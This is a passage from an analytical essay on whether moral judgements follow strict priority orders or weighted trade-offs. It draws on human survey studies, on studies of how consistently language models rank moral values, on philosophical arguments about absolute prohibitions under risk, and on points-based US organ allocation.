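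These figures help answer how much of the poor prediction in the life jacket survey was due to inconsistent answers, a question that survey left open. If people depart from their usual answer at most 20% of the time, a model that always predicted the usual answer would be right at least 80% of the time. The models of the life jacket survey predicted 62–65% of held-back answers correctly. Participants who rushed through that survey may have been less consistent than the kidney participants, but inconsistency is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

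### Compromises between civilians and soldiers

Dilemmas over something indivisible, such as a life jacket, force everyone to sacrifice one consideration entirely. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) introduces a dilemma that allows a compromise. A country is certain to win a war and can shorten it by bombing civilians. In one version, each civilian death saves two soldiers, and participants chose among four outcomes.

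| Civilians killed | Soldiers killed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 million |
| 1 million | 4 million |
| 2 million | 2 million |
| 3 million | 0 |

Someone who gives strict priority to civilians will always choose the first row, while someone who gives it to soldiers, or to keeping total deaths low, will always choose the last. None of these orders leads to a middle row.

Each of the 1,745 American participants answered 21 versions of the dilemma twice, under different descriptions of the war. Most (71%) made compromise judgments in at least one round. Only 367 (21%) gave the same extreme answer every time. In the baseline round, where the civilians opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts, 14% always spared the civilians and 17% always saved the soldiers, which is compatible with a strict priority.

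A plain weighted sum doesn't predict compromises either. Every civilian death saves the same number of soldiers, so if the sum favors accepting the first million deaths, it favors accepting all the others. A person who prefers a middle row must care more about sparing additional civilians when few are safe than when most are, and similarly for soldiers.

Participants who compromised often did so consistently, so the compromises were not just mistakes. Guzmán and colleagues counted how often participants contradicted themselves, for example by treating one outcome as better than another in one version and as worse in a later one. A participant could make up to 152 such contradictions across the 21 versions, and simulated participants who answered at random typically made 61. Of the real participants who compromised in the baseline round, 59% made none.

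The researchers conclude that the mind has an intuitive system for weighing moral values, and that no rigid rule could produce such consistent compromises. The second claim goes too far. Always choosing the midpoint maximises the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved, so someone who did this would almost never contradict themselves. On average, participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, which people who always choose the midpoint would not do. But that average includes participants who switched between the extremes.

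Most participants (78%) gave different answers in the two rounds. A model fitted to the average answers put 61% of the weight on civilians in the baseline round. The weight rose to 80% when the soldiers had volunteered and fell to 49% when the civilians had supported the war. A fixed ranking of civilians and soldiers can't represent these shifts.

Amounts mattered to some participants even when they could not compromise. In the six of 21 versions that offered only the two extremes, more participants chose the bombing when it saved more soldiers per civilian killed. This suggests that some people do not fall back on a priority order when they have to choose between extremes.

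### Matching and forced choice

A strict priority also implies that no amount of a lesser good can make up for the greater one. In *Moral preferences in helping dilemmas expressed by matching and forced choice*, Erlandsson, Lindkvist and colleagues (2020) tested this with pairs of medical projects that differed in one respect, such as whether they treated children or adults. Participants filled in a missing number to make the two projects equally attractive. Someone who answers that treating 150 adults is as good as treating 100 children values treating a child more than treating an adult, but does not give children strict priority.

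Later, the same people had to choose between the two projects they had matched. The researchers suggested flipping a coin or drawing a random number if both seemed equally good, so the group should have split about evenly, but it did not. The table gives results from the first study, in which 940 Swedes did the matching and 150 of them made the choices at least a month later.

| Project A or project B | Matching task: valued both groups equally | Choice task: chose A | Chose A among those who had valued A's patients more |
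|---|---|---|---|
| Children or adults | 31% | 80% | 73% |
| Women or men | 88% | 85% | 70% |
| Patients in general or smokers and drinkers | 30% | 83% | 69% |
| Swedes or Canadians | 76% | 90% | 76% |
| Existing or future patients | 19% | 81% | 74% |

The second row can be read as a priority order with the number of lives first and gender second. Nearly everyone thought 100 women and 100 men were equally worth treating, but most chose the women when they had to pick one group.

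The last column is harder to reconcile with any single order. These participants had said, for example, that more than 100 adults were needed to equal 100 children. Most then chose the children, although by their own answers the adults' project was just as good. (The 70% for women comes from only ten people.) Psychologists call this the prominence effect. The feature that people find more important or easier to justify counts for more when they choose between options than when they say what would make the options equal. Paul Slovic first reported it in 1975, in a study in which people compared baseball players.

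In the second study, 435 Americans could also say that no number would make the projects equal, as a strict priority requires. Only 2.5% did so for children and adults, 0.9% for women and men, and 1.4% for Americans and Germans. The share was highest, at 13.8%, for existing and future patients. Yet 83% of those who had valued children more then chose the project that treated fewer children.

It is unclear which task comes closer to what people value. Erlandsson and colleagues found that some preferences appear only when people have to choose. The clearest case is the preference for women over men, which hardly anyone expressed in the matching task. The life jacket survey consisted of choices and rankings, so if choosing gives extra weight to the most prominent feature, its participants will look more lexicographic than they would if the researchers had asked them to state acceptable trade-offs.

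### Adding a worse option

Another test adds an option that nobody should want. Suppose rescue plan A has a 40% chance of saving 25 people, and plan B has a 30% chance of saving 33. A third plan, with a 40% chance of saving 22, is worse than A in one respect and better in none, so it shouldn't affect the choice between A and B. Under either a priority order or a weighted sum, the third plan can never win, and adding it doesn't change how A and B are ranked.

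In *Ethical choice reversals*, Hao and Lewis (2024) found that participants making ethical choices chose plan A more often when a third plan was inferior to A, and plan B more often when the third plan was inferior to B. The pattern closely matched that of an earlier experiment with gambles for money, in which people switched in this way about 15–20% of the time. This pattern, called the attraction effect, is evidence against every model that gives a person one fixed ranking.

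The effect varied between scenarios, particularly when the options had features whose values people rank differently. People may then disagree about which plan is inferior. If one plan helps children and an otherwise identical plan helps the elderly, participants who favour the elderly will see the first plan as worse, while others will see the second as worse. Hao and Lewis modelled each person's ranking of a feature's values, which corresponds to the direction in a lexicographic model. These rankings explained part of the variation.

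### Protected values and taboo trade-offs

The best-known evidence for strict priorities concerns protected values, a term the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca introduced in 1997. People say they would not trade these values for any amount of something else. Someone might say that no economic benefit could justify driving a species to extinction. People with a protected value also tend to care less about quantity, so causing one extinction may seem to them as wrong as causing several. A rule that considers only which option is ahead, and not by how much, is also insensitive to quantity.

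Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied what they called taboo trade-offs, in which someone weighs such a value against money. In an experiment published in 2000, participants judged a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend a million dollars on saving a young boy or keep it for other needs. They objected to weighing the boy's life against money, and thought less of an administrator who deliberated for a long time than of one who decided quickly, even if both saved the boy. But when the choice was between two sick children, they thought better of the administrator who deliberated.

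This supports a priority order with a prohibition at the top, but gives little support to an order that ranks age above dependents and dependents above health. Comparing patients on such features is more like the choice between two sick children, where people expect careful weighing.

Even the prohibitions may be less strict than people say. Baron and Sarah Leshner reported in 2000 that people often gave up an absolute position after thinking of counterexamples, or when the harm to the protected value was small and unlikely. Similarly, most participants in the war dilemma study accepted some civilian deaths, although deliberately killing civilians is among the clearest candidates for an absolute prohibition.

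### Always choosing on the same feature

Health researchers often use surveys in which people choose repeatedly between two treatments or patients described by several features. Some respondents always choose the option that is best on one feature, such as the chance of success. They could be following a priority order, but there are at least two other possible explanations.

People who weigh attributes against each other can appear to choose by a fixed order if they give one attribute a large weight and the survey offers a limited range of options. Suppose each percentage point of a treatment's success rate is worth one point to a respondent, and differences in cost, waiting time and side effects are together worth at most 15. If the survey offers only success rates of 50%, 70% and 90%, the smallest difference is 20 points, so the respondent will always choose the more successful treatment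 when the rates differ. If it offered 70% and 75%, the same person might accept the lower rate for a shorter wait.

Fatigue may also lead someone who has answered many long questions to look at a single line of the table just to finish. In the kidney study with repeated sessions, participants with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues could not tell whether these people were tired or had become clearer about what mattered to them. A system that copies their later answers could therefore be adopting either a shortcut or a considered view.

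A short survey also produces such patterns by chance. A respondent who answers eight questions at random has a 1 in 256 chance of always choosing a given value of a given feature. Six features with two values each allow 12 such patterns, so up to 5% of random respondents would appear to follow a single feature.

The analysis depends on why a respondent always follows one feature. For such a respondent, a weighted-sum model fits better and better as the weight of that feature grows, so standard fitting methods find no finite best value. Dropping these respondents would solve the technical problem, but it could also exclude people who hold strict priorities. It would be more informative to add questions in which the favoured feature differs only slightly and all the other features favour the other option, and to repeat early questions near the end to check for fatigue.

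### Do language models rank moral values?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer the same kinds of comparison questions. They generate text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. With some models, researchers can therefore see how likely each answer is without asking the same question many times.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. They used seven moral principles, including physical care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Each question described two wrongs that violated different principles and asked which was worse. The researchers presented all 21 pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 answers per model, or 60 sets in all.

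If a model had a fixed priority order over the principles, its 21 answers would fit a single ranking. The answers of a model that gave each principle a weight would also fit a single ranking, so this result does not distinguish a priority order from weights.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the more likely answers fitted one ranking. Chance would produce far fewer, since only 5,040 of the about 2.1 million ways to answer 21 such questions, or roughly 1 in 400, correspond to a ranking. But the preferences were often weak. The model gave at least a 90% probability to the answer implied by the ranking for every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of which came from GPT-5.2.

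The rankings also depended on which wrong came first in the question. Swapping the two changed the ranking, or how the answers failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. At one severity level, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven before the swap and the second least bad after it.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking, with physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this average ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. The researchers call the apparent ranking an artefact of averaging, which seems right for the averaging over different stories. Averaging over the two orders of presentation is easier to defend, since it cancels out a tendency to favour whichever option comes first.

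The test could overstate or understate how closely models follow a fixed order. Human raters judged the physical-care stories more severe than the loyalty stories at every level, so a model that judged only severity would appear to put care above loyalty. The researchers also had to switch off the models' step-by-step reasoning to read the probabilities, and models that reason before they answer may be more consistent.

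### Several orderings in one model

Inconsistent answers could come from one ranking plus noise, or from switching between several rankings that are each consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) compared these explanations in seven open-weight models: DeepSeek-R1 14B, GPT-OSS 20B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B, OLMo 3 7B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Qwen 3.6 35B. In one of the four tasks, the models saw pairs drawn from 50 Moral Machine characters and chose which of the two a runaway car should hit.

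The researchers first showed that a single ranking with independent random errors could not explain most models' answers. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Inconsistencies remained when the researchers kept the wording and option order constant.

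They then fitted a model that draws one of up to five rankings at random for each answer and applies it with some noise. In most cases, it predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking, and the gains on the Moral Machine task were among the largest. The effective number of rankings, which gives less weight to rarely used ones, varied widely on that task.

| Source of the answers | Effective number of rankings |
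|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 |
| Human visitors | 2.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 |

The highest figures are uncertain, because the method became less reliable in tests on simulated data with five true rankings. The human figure combines data from many visitors, so different rankings may belong to different people. The most common ranking, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favours doctors and executives at their expense.

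Chawla and colleagues suggest thinking of a language model as a parliament with several value systems. But their results on factual questions show that a model can evidently have several rankings because it is confused about certain items. When they asked which of two US cities had more people, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Something similar could happen with moral questions, so several rankings may not mean several value systems.

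The same mixture idea did worse in the study by Wasson and colleagues, where only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a combination of rankings. Their test was stricter, because it required all 21 probabilities to be exactly consistent with a mixture, while Chawla and colleagues allowed for noise and tested only which model predicted better. Neither group checked whether a ranking follows from priorities among features. A consistent ranking of 50 characters could come from putting age first and profession second, from adding up points, or in some other way.

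### How language models combine good and bad acts

In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how ten models combine several pieces of information about one person. Four models came from US companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and six from Chinese companies (Qwen3.5-Flash, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K2.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax-M2.5). Each model first compared people described by a single act, and the researchers used its choices to rate 229 acts on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The model then compared people described by two acts, which gave a rating for each of 160 combinations.

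The sum of the two acts' separate ratings explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of their combinations. Zhang and colleagues point out that any rule in which every act counts will produce a high figure, so this fit does not show that the models simply add. They therefore compared two groups of combinations with nearly equal sums. The first paired an extreme virtue with a minor wrong, and the second paired two minor virtues. All ten models rated the first group higher, so the most extreme act counted for more in combination than it did alone. The average difference was 35 points, which under the usual Elo formula means winning about 55% of direct comparisons.

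The models were fairly consistent in how they combined acts. When one model rated a combination higher or lower than the sum predicted, the others tended to do the same, with an average correlation of 0.57. On five comparisons of this type, all ten models favoured the same side, while 25 human participants were divided.

The result also rules out one plausible priority order for these models, in which avoiding wrongdoing comes first and good deeds only break ties. A judge who followed that order would always prefer the person with two minor virtues to the person with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong.

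## Which moral trade-offs can a priority order not express?

In the life jacket survey, getting the jacket raised a passenger's chance of survival by 1 to 50 percentage points. If a priority order puts age first and favours the young, it gives the jacket to a 31-year-old whose chance would rise by 1 point rather than to a 32-year-old whose chance would rise by 50. In 100 such cases, this order would save one extra life on average, while giving the jacket to the 32-year-old would save 50.

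Most pairs are less extreme, but age still decides nearly all of them. If ages are spread evenly from 5 to 72, two random passengers have the same age in only one pair out of 68, and the order ignores the survival gain in all the others. If the gains are also spread evenly and are unrelated to age, each jacket raises the recipient's chance of survival by about 25.5 points on average, roughly what drawing lots would achieve. Putting the gain first would raise the average to 33.8 points, but it would also give the jacket to a 72-year-old with a gain of 31 points rather than a 5-year-old with a gain of 30.

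Recording age in bands fixes the problem in the first example. If the bands are 20–39 and 40–59, the 31-year-old and the 32-year-old tie, and if the survival gain comes next, the 32-year-old gets the jacket. But the problem remains at each boundary, where a 39-year-old with a gain of 1 point still beats a 40-year-old with a gain of 50. Within a band, age no longer counts, so a 39-year-old with a gain of 21 points beats a 20-year-old with a gain of 20. Wider bands create fewer boundaries but treat more people as the same age.

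### Four judgements that a plain order can't represent

The survival example is an instance of the first judgement in this list.

- A large advantage on a lesser feature can outweigh a small disadvantage on a more important one. A priority order can't allow this, since it ignores the size of differences.
- Several lesser reasons can add up. Suppose one kidney patient has waited a month longer than another, who has three children, would gain more years of life and once donated an organ. If waiting time comes first, the other patient's three advantages count for nothing, even if the person choosing thinks that any two of them would be enough.
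- A feature may matter only in some circumstances. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States. As OPTN (2025) describes its kidney policy, the best fifth of kidneys are matched to the fifth of candidates likely to live longest after a transplant. A single order of patient features can't restrict longevity to those kidneys. Wherever longevity stands in the order, it favours the longer-lived of two otherwise identical patients, whatever the kidney.
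- A middle value may be best. A medic with little time may treat the moderately wounded first, because the lightly wounded will live anyway and the worst cases will probably die anyway. If the only recorded feature is how severe the wound is, neither "more severe first" nor "less severe first" matches this policy.

A weighted sum of the same features can represent the first two judgements but not the last two. Like a priority order, it gives each feature a single direction, and each feature adds the same amount to the score whatever the other features are. The last two problems therefore come from the simplicity of both models rather than from strict priority. Choosing better features can sometimes solve them. For example, if the medic's records include how much treatment would improve each person's chances, "larger improvement first" reproduces the policy.

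The first two limits are harder to remove, because ruling out such trade-offs is what strict priority means.

### Strict priority when the facts are uncertain

Someone could accept this about age and dependents but still want strict priority for a few grave prohibitions, such as never killing an innocent person. Such a prohibition is a yes-or-no feature, and in most everyday choices every option complies with it. The options then tie on it, and the choice depends on lower-priority considerations.

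Uncertainty disrupts this arrangement. A person who doesn't know whether an act would kill someone can at best estimate the probability, and two options rarely have exactly the same probability. The yes-or-no feature becomes a finely graded one, like age in years, so the lower priorities are hardly ever used. Economists raise a similar objection about self-interest. According to Bet On It's *Morality, Prudence, Desire*, people who gave strict priority to a long life would have to spend all their time and resources protecting themselves, and could not take even a tiny risk for a huge joy.

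Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks how likely an act must be to break a prohibition before no benefit can justify the act. He considers three answers and finds a problem with each.

If any probability of breaking a rule above zero is enough to forbid an act, almost everything is forbidden. For example, Immanuel Kant held that one must always keep one's promises, and any act has some tiny chance of breaking a promise the person made long ago and has forgotten. If an act is forbidden only when it is certain to break the rule, the prohibition almost never applies, since hardly anything is certain. The remaining option is to set a threshold, such as 5%, so that benefits can justify a risk below it but never one above it.

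*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) raised a problem for thresholds. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people, and the only way to save a group is to shoot the skier who threatens it. The paper considers a moral theory that permits killing a skier who is doing this deliberately but absolutely forbids killing one who is unaware of the danger.

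Suppose each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, independently of the other, and the threshold is 5%. Each shot considered alone is permissible. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96, or 7.84%, so shooting both is forbidden.

One could reply that the theory judges each act separately, so two permissible shots are permissible together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a variant in which a marksman can hit both skiers with one bullet. The theory forbids this shot because its 7.84% risk exceeds the 5% threshold, but it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters. The choice of 5% rather than 4% or 6% also seems arbitrary.

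### Can the threshold be repaired?

Huemer generalises the puzzle into the principle that if it is right to do A whether or not one also does B, and right to do B whether or not one also does A, then it is right to do both. The principle doesn't apply if cutting either of two wires would defuse a bomb but cutting both would set it off, because it then isn't right to cut the red wire if one also cuts the blue. The skiers are different, because shooting one does not change what happens on the other slope.

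The same problem affects goods with strict priority. Huemer imagines a donor who believes that a new artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of poverty relief, but who applies this priority only when the chance of a masterpiece is above some threshold. Two artists each need $10,000, and each one's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold. Each gift on its own is a mistake, because the money would do more good for the poor. But the two gifts together bring the chance of a masterpiece above the threshold, so the donor should make both.

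A natural repair is to apply the threshold to everything a person does, so that shooting the first skier uses up most of the permitted risk. Huemer tests this on criminal trials. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. Suppose the threshold is 5%, and courts convict only if the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or 0.005%, which is far stricter than any real standard of proof. If every conviction carried a 0.005% risk, the chance that the courts had punished at least one innocent person would pass 5% after about 1,000 convictions, and they would have to stop. If each juror counted only their own verdicts, the proof needed to convict a defendant would depend on which trials the jurors had sat on before.

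*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) proposes another repair, applying the threshold separately to each person who might be wronged. Neither skier then faces more than a 4% risk of wrongful death, so shooting both is permissible. This repair also allows a criminal justice system, as long as no individual defendant faces too high a risk.

In Huemer's counterexample, a soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by having a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, which would certainly kill a million civilians. A 10% threshold on individual risk forbids the shooting but permits destroying the city, because no one in the ten cities faces a risk above 10%. This seems to me a decisive objection to using the individual threshold as the whole test, although the threshold might work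 alongside a limit on the total number of victims.

### Lexicographic expected value

Decision theorists usually handle risk with expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If we represented strict priority by giving a forbidden act an infinitely negative value, this calculation could not distinguish a slight risk of killing someone from a near certainty, because 1% of infinity is as large as 99% of infinity.

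Lexicographic expected value avoids this by keeping two separate numbers. For the skiers, these are the expected number of innocent skiers killed and the number of people saved from the avalanches, in that order. The option with the lower first number is better, and the second number matters only if the first numbers are equal.

| Action | Expected innocent skiers killed | People saved |
|---|---|---|
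| Shoot neither skier | 0 | 0 |
| Shoot one | 0.04 | 10 |
| Shoot both | 0.08 | 20 |

This method solves two of the problems. It can rank any two risks, which helps when every option risks a grave wrong. Its advice about combinations is also consistent, because the expected numbers can be added. For example, shooting one skier is worse than shooting neither, and shooting both is worse than shooting one.

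But this approach doesn't stop tiny probabilities from dominating. The person with the rifle would still have to let 20 people die even if each skier had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the approach implausibly fanatical when used on its own.

Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Moral priorities under risk*, combines lexicographic values with permission to ignore sufficiently small probabilities, so one may drive a friend to the airport despite the remote chance of hitting a pedestrian. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls the general strategy "discounting" and notes that it lets absolutist theories give sufficient guidance about risk.

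However, the permission to ignore small probabilities is also a threshold, so the skier example is a problem here too. If one may ignore risks below 5%, shooting one skier becomes better than shooting neither, but shooting both, with a risk of 7.84%, remains worse than shooting neither. A much lower threshold would make such cases rarer in daily life, but large institutions like courts would still face them.

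Ignoring small probabilities also requires deciding what counts as a single probability. A 2% risk of killing someone might consist of 40 different accidents, each with a probability of 0.05%. Someone who ignored each accident because it was so unlikely would ignore the whole risk.

In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach has since proved both possibility and impossibility results about moral constraints under uncertainty. He argues that critics have conflated several types of theory, so a result against one type doesn't necessarily count against the others.

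*Axiological absolutism and risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) offers a different defence, which uses a single number and ordinary expected value but caps how much the lesser good can be worth. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, saving lives is never worth more than 100 in total, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. No number of lives saved can then justify a killing that is certain to happen. But a 5% risk of such a killing counts as only −50, so a large enough rescue can justify it.

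The ceiling also has odd effects. Suppose that saving *n* people is worth 100 × *n*/(*n* + 10), which approaches 100 but never reaches it. Saving ten people is worth 50, and a 4% risk of killing an innocent skier counts 40 against shooting, so it is right to shoot one skier to save ten people. But saving twenty people is worth only about 67, and the two risks together count 80 against shooting, so it is wrong to shoot both skiers to save twenty.

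This doesn't break Huemer's principle, because whether it is right to shoot the second skier now depends on whether one has shot the first. But the second group of ten people may then die because someone has already saved the first group, which is hard to justify to those in the second.

### What strict priority protects

Giving up strict priority also has a drawback. Lazar and Lee-Stronach describe the common view that no number of mild headaches could outweigh a life. A weighted sum that gives a headache any weight implies that some number could, however much weight it gives the life. If a life counts as much as a billion headaches, preventing a billion and one headaches would be better than saving the life.

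Many philosophers have thought that there is at least one good or prohibition that no amount of other goods can outweigh. Anscombe's rule against punishing the innocent is one example. Derek Parfit suggested that the loss of Mozart's music would be worse than the loss of any quantity of lesser goods. He wanted to avoid the conclusion that enough mediocre pleasure could make up for losing the best things in life. John Stuart Mill is often read as holding a similar view about intellectual and sensory pleasures.

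Strict priority also has defenders in environmental policy. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* uses it to state the precautionary principle, which some researchers favour over maximising expected value when severe harms such as catastrophic climate change are possible.

Huemer thinks a moderate view can keep most of what matters. On this view, an injustice that is sure to happen counts against an act with some large finite weight, and a 10% chance of it counts with a tenth of that weight, so the weight rises gradually with the risk. Rights are very important, but extreme circumstances can outweigh them. Huemer sees no evidence that favours absolutism over this view. But someone who believes an innocent prisoner should not be punished, whatever the benefits, would say the moderate view gets this case wrong.

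According to Bet On It, Huemer himself endorses one strict ordering in *Ethical Intuitionism*, where he argues that morality should take precedence over prudence, and prudence over desire. He ranks prudence above desire on the grounds that a correct prudential judgement has already taken the person's desires into account. This ordering doesn't discard information the way "age first" does, because it ranks verdicts that people reach after weighing the lower-ranked considerations.

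These arguments support strict priority for a few prohibitions or especially important goods, which resemble the protected values that many people profess. They don't support letting a one-year difference in age outweigh a 50-point difference in survival chance, since nobody argues that being 31 rather than 32 is too important to trade for anything else.

### Lung allocation by points

American organ allocation has been moving away from strict ordering. Under the older policies, a computer sorted patients into ordered classes, and patients in one class received offers before those in the next. For lungs, distance was one of the main criteria. Patients at hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the donor generally came before those further away, so a healthier patient at 249 miles could be offered a lung before a very sick one at 251.

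In March 2023, OPTN replaced the lung classes with a composite score under a policy called continuous distribution. The official aim was to remove hard boundaries between classes and consider all of a patient's characteristics together. Cleveland Clinic's *Looking at the impact of the new lung transplant allocation system* explains that giving distance a smaller role would let the sickest patients receive lungs from a wider area. OPTN (2023) listed utility, equity, and transparency and autonomy as the guiding principles for the corresponding kidney project.

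The table shows the maximum points for each consideration, out of 100. The figures come from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025).

| Consideration | From March 2023 | From May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over a year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years with a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Difficulty of finding a match (blood type, immune sensitivity, height) | 15 | 14.17 |
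| Being under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 | 4.72 |
| Short distance between the hospitals | 10 | 15 |

The score is a weighted sum, but some features are transformed nonlinearly before they are added. If a patient can expect to live *d* of the next 365 days without a transplant, the share of the urgency points they receive is (25^(1 − *d*/365) − 1)/24. Someone who would survive the whole year gets none, someone who can expect half a year gets a sixth, and the share rises steeply towards the maximum as expected survival gets shorter. Losing a month of expected life adds more points when the patient has little time left, which a weighted sum of days could not represent.

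Distance now has a curve without sudden jumps. Being 251 rather than 249 nautical miles from the donor costs a patient 0.0025 points.

### How officials chose the weights

A weighted score can express trade-offs that ordered classes can't, but someone has to choose the weights. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, by Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025), describes how researchers helped the OPTN kidney committee choose them. Their new algorithm cut the time needed to simulate one year of allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds, so simulating a thousand policies took about four hours instead of more than eight months. Committee members could compare the results on a website and search for weights that served several goals at once. Simulations can estimate the effects of a set of weights, but the committee still has to decide how many more deaths or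 how much more travel to accept for greater fairness to one group.

The OPTN Board chose the 2026 lung weights differently. In an emergency action in November 2025, it raised the weight on distance from 10 to 15 points and cut every other weight by the same proportion, so weights of 25 became 23.61. The Board wanted to reduce travel and the number of hospitals involved in each offer, because organisations were increasingly allocating lungs "out of sequence", meaning to patients who were not next on the ranked list.

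The policy changed more than the new weights alone would show, because the Board also replaced the distance curve. Under the published formulas, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor used to get about 1.3 points fewer than one 400 nautical miles away. The difference is now 9 points, about seven times as large.

Patients with type O blood can usually accept lungs only from type O donors, so they get extra points, while patients with type AB can accept lungs of any type and get none. For lungs from a type O donor, a type O patient 1,000 miles away used to rank above an otherwise identical type AB patient 400 miles away, because 5 points for blood type outweighed 1.3 for distance. Now the AB patient ranks higher, because 9 points for distance outweigh 4.72 for blood type.

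The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, objected that modelling presented to the lung committee showed such a shift would raise waiting-list mortality, particularly among hard-to-match patients. It also argued that the problem of out-of-sequence allocation had largely resolved itself for lungs. The foundation reports that the committee's medical experts unanimously opposed the change. The change took effect in May 2026 and will expire after twelve months unless the Board makes it permanent.

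### Results for lungs

A 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list in the first three years of the lung score, with no loss in short-term survival after the operation. Short patients, women and some patients with sensitised immune systems appear to have gained better access, but patients with type O blood and the most highly sensitised patients remained at a disadvantage. Lungs also travelled further.

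Most of these results come from comparing the periods before and after the change, so they can't separate the effect of the score from everything else that changed in those years. The rise in out-of-sequence allocation is a particular problem, because a policy has less effect when people don't follow its ranking. The results are good evidence that a composite score can work at national scale, but weaker evidence about how many lives it saved.

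### Kidneys and hearts in late 2026

The kidney project has been stalled since July 1, 2025, when the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, paused all new work on continuous distribution until the network had dealt with out-of-sequence allocation. One member of the kidney committee was disappointed and argued that the two efforts could proceed together. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) confirmed in January that the pause would last until the problem was corrected.

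There was no public sign of a restart by late October 2026. The government had just published a national kidney plan, and Mintz's *HHS's Kidney Care Plan Puts Hospitals In The Spotlight* (2026) describes its main themes as accountability, payment incentives and closer oversight. Kidneys therefore still go to patients by ordered classes.

Heart allocation also uses classes, with six levels of urgency. HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) reports a study by Lyden and colleagues that compared these levels with a continuous risk score based on laboratory results and treatments. The accuracy measure was roughly the chance that a method ranks a patient who soon dies above one who survives longer. It averaged 0.81 for the score and 0.69 for the six levels, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

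The researchers then reranked the candidates for 45,530 donor hearts. Among first-ranked candidates, the observed six-week death rate without a transplant was 11.2% under the current system and 15.7% under the new score, so the new score put sicker people first. This comparison shows how much information coarse classes can lose in measuring urgency, but not whether urgency should give way to other considerations.

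Classes may still be useful when the measurements are poor. The kidney committee considered matching long-lasting kidneys to long-lived patients across the whole range, but decided to keep the boundary at the top fifth even in the new system. It doubted that the formulas for kidney quality and patient survival were accurate enough elsewhere, and worried about access for patients in the middle. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) includes a public request to check whether small differences in the composite score mean anything, and whether categories might be necessary after all. Scores computed to several decimal places almost never tie, so when two patients' scores differ by less than the error in the survival estimates, chance largely determines who gets the kidney.

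## Can thresholds, exceptions and feature scoring overcome these limits?

Several models relax the plain lexicographic rule. Some ignore small differences, some let the priorities depend on the circumstances, and some score each feature value and add up the scores. Each can express some judgements that a plain order can't, but each also either allows inconsistent choices, requires more data or gives up strict priority.

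### Semiorders and the cycle problem

A lexicographic semiorder treats two options as tied on a feature unless they differ by more than a threshold. Suppose age comes first, younger is better, and differences of up to ten years count as ties. If survival gain comes second, the 32-year-old who would gain 50 points now gets the jacket ahead of the 31-year-old who would gain 1. Unlike age bands, this rule has no fixed boundaries, so a 39-year-old and a 40-year-old also tie.

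However, the rule can fail to rank three people.

| | Age | Survival gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gita | 20 | 10 points |
| Hugo | 28 | 20 points |
| Ines | 36 | 30 points |

Gita and Hugo are eight years apart, so they tie on age and Hugo wins on survival gain. Hugo and Ines are also eight years apart, so they tie on age too, and Ines wins on survival gain. But Gita is 16 years younger than Ines, so Gita beats Ines on age. Each person loses to one of the others, so if a rescuer compares two of them and then compares the winner with the third, the third always gets the jacket.

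The cycle arises because several small differences can add up to a large one. Age bands avoid it because if two people are each in the same band as a third, they are also in the same band as each other. A designer who wants to ignore small age differences therefore has to accept either arbitrary boundaries or possible cycles.

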